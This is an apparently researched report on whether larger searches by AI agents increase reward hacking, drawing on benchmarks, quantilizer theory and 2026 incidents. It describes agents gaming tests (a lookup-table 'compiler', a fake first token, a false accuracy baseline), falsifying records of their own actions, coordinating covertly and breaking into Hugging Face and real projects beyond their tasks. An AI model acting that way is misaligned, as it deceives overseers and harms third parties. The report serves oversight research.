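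Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. When quality and error follow a joint normal distribution, expected quality changes in proportion to the required score, at the rate

(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*),

where *a* is the variance of quality, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, which is negative if errors tend to be larger where quality is lower. Whenever quality varies more than the error, the rate is positive and more selection helps. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign", because quality keeps rising even though the score tells less and less about differences among the top outputs. But if *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the rate is −0.25, and every further point of score costs a quarter of a point of quality.

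They also construct a heavy-tailed example in which quality falls to its minimum. In this example, quality falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what the case where error and quality are independent would suggest. An overseer would therefore need to know how the errors relate to quality as well as how large they get, and can learn that only by assessing some high-scoring outputs directly.

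Developers can also change the selection rule. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Yu, Wu and Block lower the scores of unusual answers, reasoning that a reward model is least reliable on kinds of answers that were rare in its training data. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one, then subtract the network's prediction error from the answer's score. The error tends to be larger for answers unlike those the network was trained on.

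On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, accuracy with ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%, a much smaller decline. The reward model had given high scores to long, elaborate answers, including wrong ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks from other fields, the reward model was so unreliable that accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. With the combined score, accuracy fell less, from 18.5% to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best, ending at 22.1%.

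These results are evidence against any fixed link between the number of attempts and harm, because the same 512 candidates produced a large decline or almost none depending on how the system chose among them. The method has a weakness, though, since a brilliant answer can be as unusual as an exploit, and an exploit that the base model produces often would not look unusual.

### Choosing at random from the best

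A different rule gives a guarantee without requiring anyone to recognise exploits. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected score, takes the top fraction *q* and picks one at random, weighted by their original probabilities. The base distribution might describe what a human would do, or what a language model does without selection.

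Restricting the choice to the top fraction *q* makes each remaining action 1/*q* times as likely and rules out the rest. As long as harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. That is at most 10 times as much for the top 10%, and 100 times for the top 1%. This limit holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought of when writing the score. MIRI adds that no other strategy achieves a higher expected score while keeping expected harm within this limit.

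Best-of-n with 100 candidates has the same hundredfold ceiling, but a quantilizer's ceiling doesn't rise with more candidates. Suppose the company generates 10,000 programs, and on average one is an exploit. If it keeps the top scorer, it gets an exploit 63% of the time. If it picks at random from the best 100, it gets one about 1% of the time. Under the earlier assumptions about quality, the random pick averages about 0.985 in quality, slightly better than best-of-n achieves at any number of runs.

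The guarantee protects only against harms that are rare enough in the base distribution. If a single run has a 2% chance of deleting customer records, a hundredfold ceiling sets no limit, because 100 times 2% is more than 100%. Taylor shows that quantilizers also behave poorly when ordinary actions are already very harmful or very valuable. A quantilizer may also rule out the best solutions, because it is designed to stop short of full optimization.

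Taylor also identifies a problem with repeated choices. If an agent picks from the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps, each choice is at most 10 times as likely as under the base model, but the whole sequence can be 10¹⁰ times as likely. Ten individually ordinary steps can therefore form a sequence that the base model would almost never produce. To keep the guarantee, the company would have to rank and choose whole runs.

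### When each attempt learns from the last

The chance that at least one candidate is bad can't exceed the sum of the candidates' individual chances, even if the candidates are related. The *n*-fold ceiling therefore holds for a thousand near-copies as well as for independent candidates, provided each candidate's own chance of being bad stays at *p*. That chance can rise in the days-long run, where the agent sees the test results and builds on its latest version.

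Suppose an exploit needs four separate changes to the program, and a fresh run makes each change with probability 1/10. All four appear together once in 10,000 runs, as before, so 40 fresh runs produce an exploit at most 0.4% of the time. Now suppose that each change raises the score, so the agent keeps each one it finds and then looks for the next. If each attempt finds the next change with probability 1/10, the agent has an exploit after 40 attempts 58% of the time, which is more than 100 times as often as with 40 fresh runs.

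A search in rounds also has a much higher ceiling. If the system picks the best of *m* candidates in each of *k* rounds and starts each round from the previous winner, it can be up to *m*ᵏ times as likely to reach a given program as it would be through *k* revisions without selection. Ten rounds of 100 candidates use only 1,000 attempts, yet the ceiling is 10²⁰. The actual increase will usually be far smaller, but the number of attempts no longer gives a useful limit on it.

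How much the agent gains from feedback depends on what the feedback rewards. If only the complete exploit raises the score, the agent has no reason to keep partial steps. An agent built on a language model can also learn from text as well as scores. An error message might include the name of the file that contains the expected answers, which could raise the chance of an exploit on each attempt from one in 10,000 to one in ten. If one agent in a group shared this discovery, the chance would rise for all of them. But feedback also helps with honest work, since a failed test often points to a real bug, and the agent may build a good database before it ever finds the exploit.

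Gao and colleagues found a similar difference between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, a training method that repeatedly adjusts a model to earn higher scores. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model the previous step produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. But reinforcement learning also needed more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it, and it peaked at a higher gold score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

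Kwa and colleagues give a more extreme example of a search that moved far from the base distribution but raised the score little. They ran 1,000 iterations of a guided search that changed words in a short text to raise its score from a reward model. A typical language model would write the resulting text about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts, so no feasible amount of best-of-n would find it. The text scored only 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and ordinary selection would have gained far more for the same KL divergence. A guided search can leave the base distribution almost immediately, but whether it finds a high-scoring exploit depends on the proxy.

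An overseer of the days-long run therefore can't rely on an exploit rate measured before the start. The company could measure the rate again during the run by pausing every few hours, starting several hundred separate attempts from the current version in a sandbox, and counting how many turn into exploits. This test would reveal a jump to one in ten, but would probably miss a rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

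## Experiments that vary the amount of search

To find out whether a longer search produces worse results, experimenters need a measure of quality that the agent can't see. *SpecBench* provides one for 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). Like the earlier database task, each has visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combine those features in ways the specification requires. Every task has a reference program that passes both sets, so a perfect score is possible.

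Zhao and colleagues take the share of visible tests that a program passes, subtract the share of hidden tests it passes, and call the difference the reward hacking gap. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 percentage points. They measured the gap in about 2,000 runs of three coding tools: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which ran several different models. They paired the tools with three search strategies:

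- AIDE is a tree search. It returns to the program with the highest visible score and branches out from there.
- Linear improves one program over and over and submits the last version.
- Autoresearch also follows a single chain, but submits the version with the highest visible score.

The days-long run in the database example would count as Linear if the company keeps the last version, or Autoresearch if it keeps the best one. The searches in *SpecBench* were much shorter, with a tree search typically finishing in two to four hours. Most runs ended with nearly perfect visible scores, but hidden scores varied widely.

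### How the gap changes during a search

Being unfinished does not seem to fully explain why early programs fail the hidden tests, because further steps did not close the gap. Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap after every step. The typical gap, averaged over the middle half of runs, stayed above zero throughout for every coding tool. In the later steps it grew for Codex and Claude Code, while for Autoresearch it stayed fairly flat. The 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, stayed high and often grew as well.

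The lookup-table "compiler" came from one of these tree searches. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler, and stored the outputs in a table. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The tree search dropped it because the table had a higher visible score. If the search had stopped before the agent built the table, it would have delivered the real compiler.

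The gap can grow even when the program improves. If the visible score rises from 50% to 95% and the hidden score from 40% to 60%, the program is better, but the gap has grown from 10 points to 35. A program that doesn't work at all has a gap of zero, and some runs on the compiler task had a gap of zero for that reason. Zhao and colleagues report the gap at each step, not the hidden score, so their results show that more search did not make the visible score trustworthy, but they don't show that it generally produced worse software.

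The same researchers include their earlier work on shorter programs as an appendix. They gave agents 43 tasks from KernelBench, where the aim is to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents could measure how fast each kernel ran by itself, and the researchers counted a task as hacked if the kernel ran faster alone but did not speed up the training of a full AI model. They also used ten problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing, where hacking meant doing better on the visible problem instances but not on the full set.

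By these definitions, the agents hacked 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs. On KernelBench, the figure rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100, though Zhao and colleagues describe these two percentages once as the share of hacked tasks and once as the difference between the success rates on the visible and the real measure. They suggest that agents find most of the legitimate gains early, so later steps increasingly produce gains that don't carry over.

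The tasks were the same at step 10 and step 100, so this is some of the better evidence that longer searches lead to more hacking. But the definition probably overstates the problem, because an honestly faster kernel may make no difference to training if it accounts for only a small part of the training time. Also, since a task can count as hacked only after the agent improves the visible measure, some of the rise would appear even if the ratio of hacked to honest improvements stayed the same.

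Asking the agents to review their own work did not reliably reduce hacking. When they reviewed it after every improvement in the visible score, hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

### Strategy, model and task size

No search strategy in *SpecBench* was consistently the worst. With Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 points under all three strategies. With Codex, tree search gave the best hidden scores and Autoresearch gave the largest gap. With OpenCode, tree search gave the largest gap.

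The choice of model mattered more. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The weaker models had larger gaps even though their visible scores were about as high. If a company gave a weak model and a strong model the same number of steps, a rule based only on search would treat them alike, even though the weak model's passing results would deserve less trust.

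Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs by what had gone wrong and found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. More often, features worked separately but failed together, or the program mishandled unusual cases. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that groups rows couldn't find columns that came from another table.

The gap therefore reflects both reward hacking and ordinary incompetence. A working compiler that wasn't built to pass the *SpecBench* tests gives some idea of how much each contributes. Anthropic's Claude wrote this 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a different set of tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible *SpecBench* tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points that arose mainly because it accepted invalid programs. The tree-search runs on the same task had a median gap of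 55 points.

The gap also grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. But program length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small tasks had features that interacted in difficult ways, and some large ones were easy to split into separate parts.

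Task size is not the same as search, and the larger tasks also had fewer visible tests per line of code, which made the proxy weaker. The short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, or about ten per thousand lines, while the long ones averaged 54 for 45,600 lines, or about one per thousand. More thorough tests had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task, more thorough tests increased the gap by 25 points.

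### A score with no upper limit

Exploits are a greater risk when the score has no upper limit, as with speed. In *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), agents had two hours and one graphics processor to set up a server that runs a language model as fast as possible. Each server's score was its speedup over a basic server, and it had to keep at least 95% of the basic server's accuracy on a set of questions. An AI judge inspected every run for forbidden tricks.

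The judge flagged 11 of the 180 main runs, or about 6%. A human check of 50 runs found that the judge had made no false accusations and missed one violation.

One flagged server appeared to produce 118 million tokens a second, which is physically implausible. It answered 122 of the 500 accuracy questions correctly, just above the required 121.6. Two agents running different models independently found a subtler trick. They had to minimise the time before the first token of the reply, so they made their servers send a blank space before starting to process the prompt. The measured delay fell below 3 milliseconds, compared with 840 for the basic server. The real answer arrived later, so the accuracy check could not catch the trick. Anyone choosing the server with the best measured speed would have ended up with one of these.

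Yet the agents in *INFERENCEBENCH* searched very little. The median run tried only one set of non-default options in two hours. When an agent restarted its server, it usually kept the same options. Conventional tuning programs, which automatically try many combinations of options, did better in the same time. The best of them averaged an 11.5-fold speedup, compared with 8.1-fold for the best agent.

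These tuning programs could not send a fake first token because they could choose only from the server software's documented settings, whereas the agents could write any code. An overseer who counted the configurations each system tried would have watched the tuning programs more closely, although only the agents could tamper with the measurement.

Changing the instructions while keeping the same time limit also had a large effect. In one test, the researchers removed a list of suggested optimizations from the prompt and kept the rules. The judge then flagged six of the 12 runs by Claude Opus 4.7. Many of these runs took a compressed copy of the model that someone else had published and served it under the original model's name. Two altered the evaluation, for instance by supplying a false accuracy baseline close to zero. The official scores remained reliable because the researchers ran their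 own evaluation elsewhere.

### Why difficulty confuses the comparison

On hard tasks, agents hack more and tend to search for longer. Records of ordinary use could therefore show a strong link between search and hacking even if neither caused the other.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, measured how a task's difficulty affects cheating. They planted ways to cheat in text-based games, such as a file containing the answer or a bug in the game's code, and wrote software that detects when an agent uses them. Five models played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty, ten times at each level. For most models and games, the share of runs with cheating rose steadily with difficulty.

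The Wordle result is a problem for any simple link between search and hacking. Players have to find a secret five-letter word, and Roth and colleagues made the game harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two. The agents had fewer chances to search honestly, and they hacked more. Looking through the files did not count as a turn, so they could still do that as much as they liked. If the strictness of oversight had depended on the number of guesses, oversight would have loosened as hacking increased.

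Suppose a coding agent takes 10 steps on easy tasks and hacks 1% of them, and takes 100 steps on hard tasks and hacks 10% of them. Hacking would be ten times as common in the long runs as in the short ones. But if the difficulty of the tasks causes the hacking, stopping the agent after 10 steps would not reduce it on the hard tasks. Comparing runs by length can also make longer searches look safer than they are. An agent that finds a file with the answer can finish immediately, so its dishonest runs may be its shortest.

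Comparisons between models have a similar problem. In *EvilGenie*, Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less than its weaker ones. But all of them faced the same tasks, and the researchers could not rule out that the more capable models would still hack on harder ones. Task difficulty may also partly explain why weaker models had larger gaps in *SpecBench*, since the same task is harder for a weaker model.

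### Experiments that keep the task the same

To separate the effect of search from that of difficulty, researchers would need to set the length of each search themselves rather than let the agent decide. They would keep the model, instructions, tools and permissions the same and assign each run a search budget at random. They would need to test every budget at every level of difficulty, because more search might help on easy tasks and hurt on hard ones. They would also need to track quality with a hidden measure as well as count exploits, since a longer search could increase both.

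Such an experiment would also need about 435 runs at each budget to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hacking from 5% to 10%. The nearest existing experiments are much smaller or measure something else. They also lengthen a single run or let the model reason for longer, so they are more relevant to the days-long run than to the 1,000 independent runs.

In one experiment, *INFERENCEBENCH* varied only the time limit, giving three Claude models one, two, four and eight hours. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from a 2.42-fold speedup at one hour to 3.37-fold at two, then fell to 3.24-fold at eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the same pattern, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 improved slowly throughout, from 1.05-fold to 1.35-fold. *INFERENCEBENCH* attributes the decline partly to a higher rate of failed or invalid runs at the longer limits, including some that the judge flagged for reward hacking.

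They don't say how many of the additional failures were hacks, and an agent with more time can also break a working server by accident. The test was probably too small to show whether more time leads to more hacks. If it used three runs per scenario, as the main experiment did, it had 36 runs at each time limit, and about two of those would be hacks at the overall rate of 6%.

Roth and colleagues let the agents play the same game ten times in a row with a memory of earlier games. Two of the five models never hacked. The other three often first hacked only after several games, and after that they almost always hacked again. In a separate test, hacking became less common as the researchers hid the answer file more deeply among other files and finally encrypted it. Both results fit the idea that an agent needs some search to find an exploit and then keeps using it. But the agents had also lost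 some of the earlier games, which may have affected their behaviour.

More effort had mostly good effects in *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026). In each of ten research projects, agents had four hours to improve the algorithm that trains an AI model. The researchers then ran the resulting code from scratch and scored it with an evaluator that the agents could not reach. A score of 0.1 matches the project's original algorithm, and 1.0 is the best possible result.

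With the time limit fixed, Chi and colleagues varied the reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons as it works. They compared the lowest setting with the highest:

| | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions that changed how the model learns | 8% | 64% |
| Evaluations the agent ran (median, Codex only) | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens the agent wrote (median, Codex only) | 11,000 | 109,000 |
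| Mean score | 0.094 | 0.196 |

Only the models that ran in Codex had the lowest effort setting, but the mean score among those models rose just as much, from 0.094 to 0.204. More effort did not always help. Claude Opus 5, the strongest system, did best at medium effort.

Nineteen of the 290 attempts produced no usable result. Twelve of these were at the two lowest effort settings, where 15% of attempts failed this way, and two were at the two highest, where about 2% did. In some cases the agent stopped without leaving a usable change to the code, and in others the code ran but saved no valid model. A rule that relaxed oversight at low effort would relax it where agents most often failed to produce a usable result.

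None of those 19 cases was a hack, and Chi and colleagues did not measure reward hacking. The agents could test their ideas as often as they liked on a measure that took fewer resources to run, so they could still have tailored their code to that measure. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the final score was lower than the original algorithm's. Chi and colleagues don't report how many of those attempts had looked like improvements on the less demanding measure.

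*Parthenon Law* (2026) found a less regular pattern when it varied only the effort setting on ten legal tasks. Average accuracy rose with effort, but GPT-5.5 did better at the high setting than at the highest. On a few tasks, accuracy at the highest setting was less than half its level at medium because the additional reasoning entrenched a wrong approach, even without an exploit.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) report the closest match to the experiment described above. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, a file that should contain an article is empty, and the model can make up a summary. In another, the model can reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. They tested six models on the same settings at low and high reasoning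 effort, which meant 2,480 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

All six models exploited the settings more often at high effort. If effort made no difference and the models were independent, that would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time. But the increases were modest, and the error bars overlapped for three of the six models. The two Claude models had their highest exploit rates, or tied for the highest, with no reasoning. A rule that relaxed oversight as reasoning decreased would have been least strict with those two models when their exploit rates were highest.

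Reasoning effort is only a rough stand-in for search. A model may consider several options as it reasons, but it doesn't receive a score for each one, and in the coding settings it could submit at most three attempts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that more reasoning could lead a model to reconsider a shortcut it would have taken by default, or help it work out one it would otherwise have missed. In their experiments, every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. In the sales task, the Claude models recorded invalid sales less often when they reasoned for longer, while OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often.

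## Large searches outside controlled experiments

Researchers were getting unintended results from large searches long before language models existed. In digital evolution, a program copies designs with random changes, scores the copies and breeds the next generation from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from the field. In one, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average speed over the ground, hoping they would evolve ways to walk. Instead, they became tall and rigid, and picked up speed by falling over.

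Some of these cases closely resemble the coding agent's. GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolution, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When researchers used it on a sorting program, their tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no items out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched files of correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate full marks.

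Fixing one loophole could expose another. Peter Krcah scored jumping creatures by the height of their centre of gravity, and some evolved into motionless towers. To prevent this, Krcah instead scored each creature by how far its lowest block rose from the ground. This produced pole-shaped creatures that tipped over and swung that block into the air.

Some exploits took little search to find. Robert Feldt expected an evolutionary algorithm to need many generations to design a controller that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. It produced nearly perfect scores almost immediately, because an enormous braking force overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and counted as zero.

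### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much larger search went beyond the test it was part of. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. Many agents ran for days. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but they attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

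*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 agent transcripts and a record of the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the safety organisation Redwood Research.

The agents all installed software through the same internal service, and some discovered that they could use it to leave messages. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. More than 50 agents were using this message board within hours. By July 13, about 1,200 had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

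The agents soon worked out how to compute the flag for any task without breaking into anything, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI apparently ran no such check, so the computed flags would have earned full marks. Hundreds of agents still spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, including falsifying records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests.

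The attack grew out of this effort. Agents targeted Hugging Face because data there might show how the scorer worked. On July 10, one agent found working login credentials that users had exposed online, and early the next day it found a flaw that let it read data from a Hugging Face server. Other agents used its posts to reproduce the result. The share of agents on the board that joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%, and about 700 agents took part in total.

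According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrative access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but Wijk and colleagues found none that tried to alert a person.

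To study motives, the investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and this was the main motive for about 60. Roughly 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. In both accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to raise their scores.

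### What could have caused it

The number of agents probably played some part, because with tens of thousands of them, at least one is likely to make even a rare discovery. But most of the agents never used the message board. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used the board were 6% of the total.

The agents shared their discoveries, so the formula for independent attempts doesn't apply here. One agent found both the credentials and the first flaw, and hundreds of others built on its work in their attacks. To learn something for the rest, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the results, even with a very long run.

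Agents also used discoveries from earlier runs. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access there. An overseer who measured only the later run's search would have missed much of the search that led to this access.

The link with impossible tasks is very strong. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be extremely hard rather than impossible, but in either case an agent that can't succeed honestly keeps looking for another way.

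Persistence and capability are harder to assess. About 95% of the attacking agents ran an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model of comparable size. The 95% figure doesn't show how much more likely the internal model was to join, because it also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. The attack also required skill, since the agents had to find previously unknown vulnerabilities, and less capable agents could have searched for just as long without getting in.

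Agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to use the message board, which is the evidence most relevant to the amount of search. OpenAI gave the agents different reasoning budgets, so this is better evidence than a comparison of runs that happened to be short or long. But an agent that works for longer also has more time to come across other agents' messages. Without the board, the effect might have been much smaller.

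Nobody has rerun the evaluation with only one of these factors changed, for example with the same agents and tasks but no way to communicate. OpenAI did later test the effect of using the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product. In preliminary results, the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI had shut down the internal model by late July, so the test may have used a different one. Still, such a large drop without any deliberate limit on search suggests that a rule based only on search effort would miss an important cause.

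Monitoring was in place but didn't stop the agents. On June 27, a security tool flagged activity from an earlier run of the same evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which examines agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

### How a shortcut spreads between agents

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied one of these causes, sharing, in a controlled experiment described in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They first produced two small models that cheat, by training them on documents about how testing software works and then rewarding them for passing tests that a program could trick. Next, they showed programs written by these models to 14 other models as examples of a teammate's work, and gave each of those 14 models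 new tasks.

Hu and colleagues counted a program as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter check that the trick couldn't fool. These are the hacking rates for four models that saw examples from the more influential of the two cheating models:

| Model | After 3 examples | After 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
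| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

More examples made a big difference to Claude Opus 4.7, but the differences between models were larger. The choice of examples also mattered, as no model's rate exceeded 28% with programs from the other cheating model, which used a cruder trick.

GPT-5.5 did hack when it got more attempts. If its first program failed, it could revise the program using the error messages, and in these cases it produced a hack 14.5% of the time after seeing three examples and 24.9% after seeing ten. The tasks it failed at first were probably harder than average, so these rates don't show the effect of extra attempts alone. But a test limited to first attempts would have found almost no hacking by GPT-5.5.

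Hu and colleagues also tested whether hacks could survive without the original cheat, using chains in which each agent saw only passing programs from the agent before it. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions diluted the hacks. On tasks that a clean agent solved at most half the time, hacks persisted in several chains and became more common in some.

A short calculation shows why difficulty matters. Suppose that a small fraction *x* of the passing programs are hacks. An agent that sees *k* of them has a chance of about *kx* of seeing a hack. If it then copies the hack with probability *θ*, and agents that see no hacks solve the task honestly with probability *u*, the fraction of hacks among the next agent's passing programs is about

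(*kθ*/*u*) × *x*.

Hacks spread if *kθ*/*u* is above 1 and die out if it is below 1, where *k* is the number of examples, *θ* is the chance of copying, and *u* is the share of tasks that agents solve honestly. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, the factor is 0.63 when agents solve 80% of tasks honestly and 1.67 when they solve 30%. If hacks start at 1% of passing programs, after three steps they would fall to about 0.2% at the 80% rate and rise to almost 5% at the 30% rate.

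As the rate of honest success approaches zero, hacks spread even if agents are only slightly willing to copy them. This may help explain why agents with impossible tasks dominated the message board in July, although they shared plans and tools as well as finished programs.

Hu and colleagues also tested ways to keep hacks out of the final product. In one experiment, an agent combined the work of one cheating agent and three clean ones. The result was almost never a hack if a clean agent's program had also passed the tests, but hacks often survived if none had. Separate reviewing agents blocked most hacks, but most reviewers let more through when they could see that a program had passed the tests. Even the best reviewers rejected some honest solutions.

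The experiment shows that hacks can spread, but not how often they would in ordinary use. The two cheating models had been trained with both the special documents and the flawed rewards. Models passed on almost nothing when they had been trained with only one of these.

### A larger search with an exact checker

In September 2026, an OpenAI search in which even more agents communicated solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then spent 17 hours putting the proof into a form that Lean, a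 program that checks every logical step, could verify.

The agents could communicate within their groups, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, nearly 40 times the number of messages and files on the July message board. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports OpenAI's estimate that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. An overseer who ranked the two searches by the number of communicating agents or messages would have put stricter controls on the one that produced the proof.

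People also guided this search while it ran. OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to different groups. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the company moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. Later, it collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. In July, the agents had handled most of this kind of coordination themselves.

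An exact checker greatly reduces the risk that selection will favor a bad result. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a persuasive but faulty proof gets no credit. This makes *p* close to zero in the earlier formula for the chance of ending up with an exploit. If one attempt in a billion could fool the checker, a million independent attempts would have a 0.1% chance of producing a false proof that it accepts. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct.

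ExploitGym's scorer also gave a yes-or-no answer, but a flag is only evidence of a break-in, and the agents found a way to get the flag without the break-in. In contrast, the mathematicians wanted the valid proof itself. The database in the earlier examples is more like ExploitGym, since passing its tests is only evidence that it works.

Exact checkers have weaknesses too. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a language model may rewrite a problem into an easier one and prove that without showing that the two are the same, so somebody still has to confirm that the checked statement is the right one. Checkers can also contain bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a false proof. Lean's developers fixed part of the problem within about three hours and the rest within five days. A careful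 reader could have noticed a warning sign, because a list of the proof's assumptions showed that it relied on more software than usual. A search with millions of attempts might well find such a bug, particularly if it cannot prove the real theorem.

Checking the finished proof also doesn't show how the agents found it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on a similar approach, and Live Science reports that he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on drafts he had put into the company's coding tool. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw his work, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from his use of its products helped improve its models.

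The setting matters as much as the checker. People can ignore a failed proof, but a failed attempt to break into a server may already have damaged it. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents throughout the Navier–Stokes search, and it describes no escape. But it had strengthened its isolation and monitoring since July, and it used a different model on a different kind of task. The two cases show that a huge search can end well, but not how much of the difference was due to the checker.

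### Attacks without a mass search

A much smaller set of runs also led to attacks on real targets. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the agents had internet access and that AISI had disabled filters meant to prevent misuse.

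Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* reports the Institute's figures. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI discovered this on July 28, after its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all related evaluations. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found no resulting harm.

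A limit on the number of runs would have done little to prevent this. About 8% of the runs included an unsanctioned action, and at that rate, nine runs would be more likely than not to include at least one. The agents may have tried many approaches within a run, so search could still have contributed, but not on the scale of the mass search in the OpenAI incident.

Anthropic investigated several incidents in which its models acted on the real internet during cybersecurity tests. It found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and that they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The model and its permissions seem to explain these incidents better than the amount of search does.

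### Which searches get recorded

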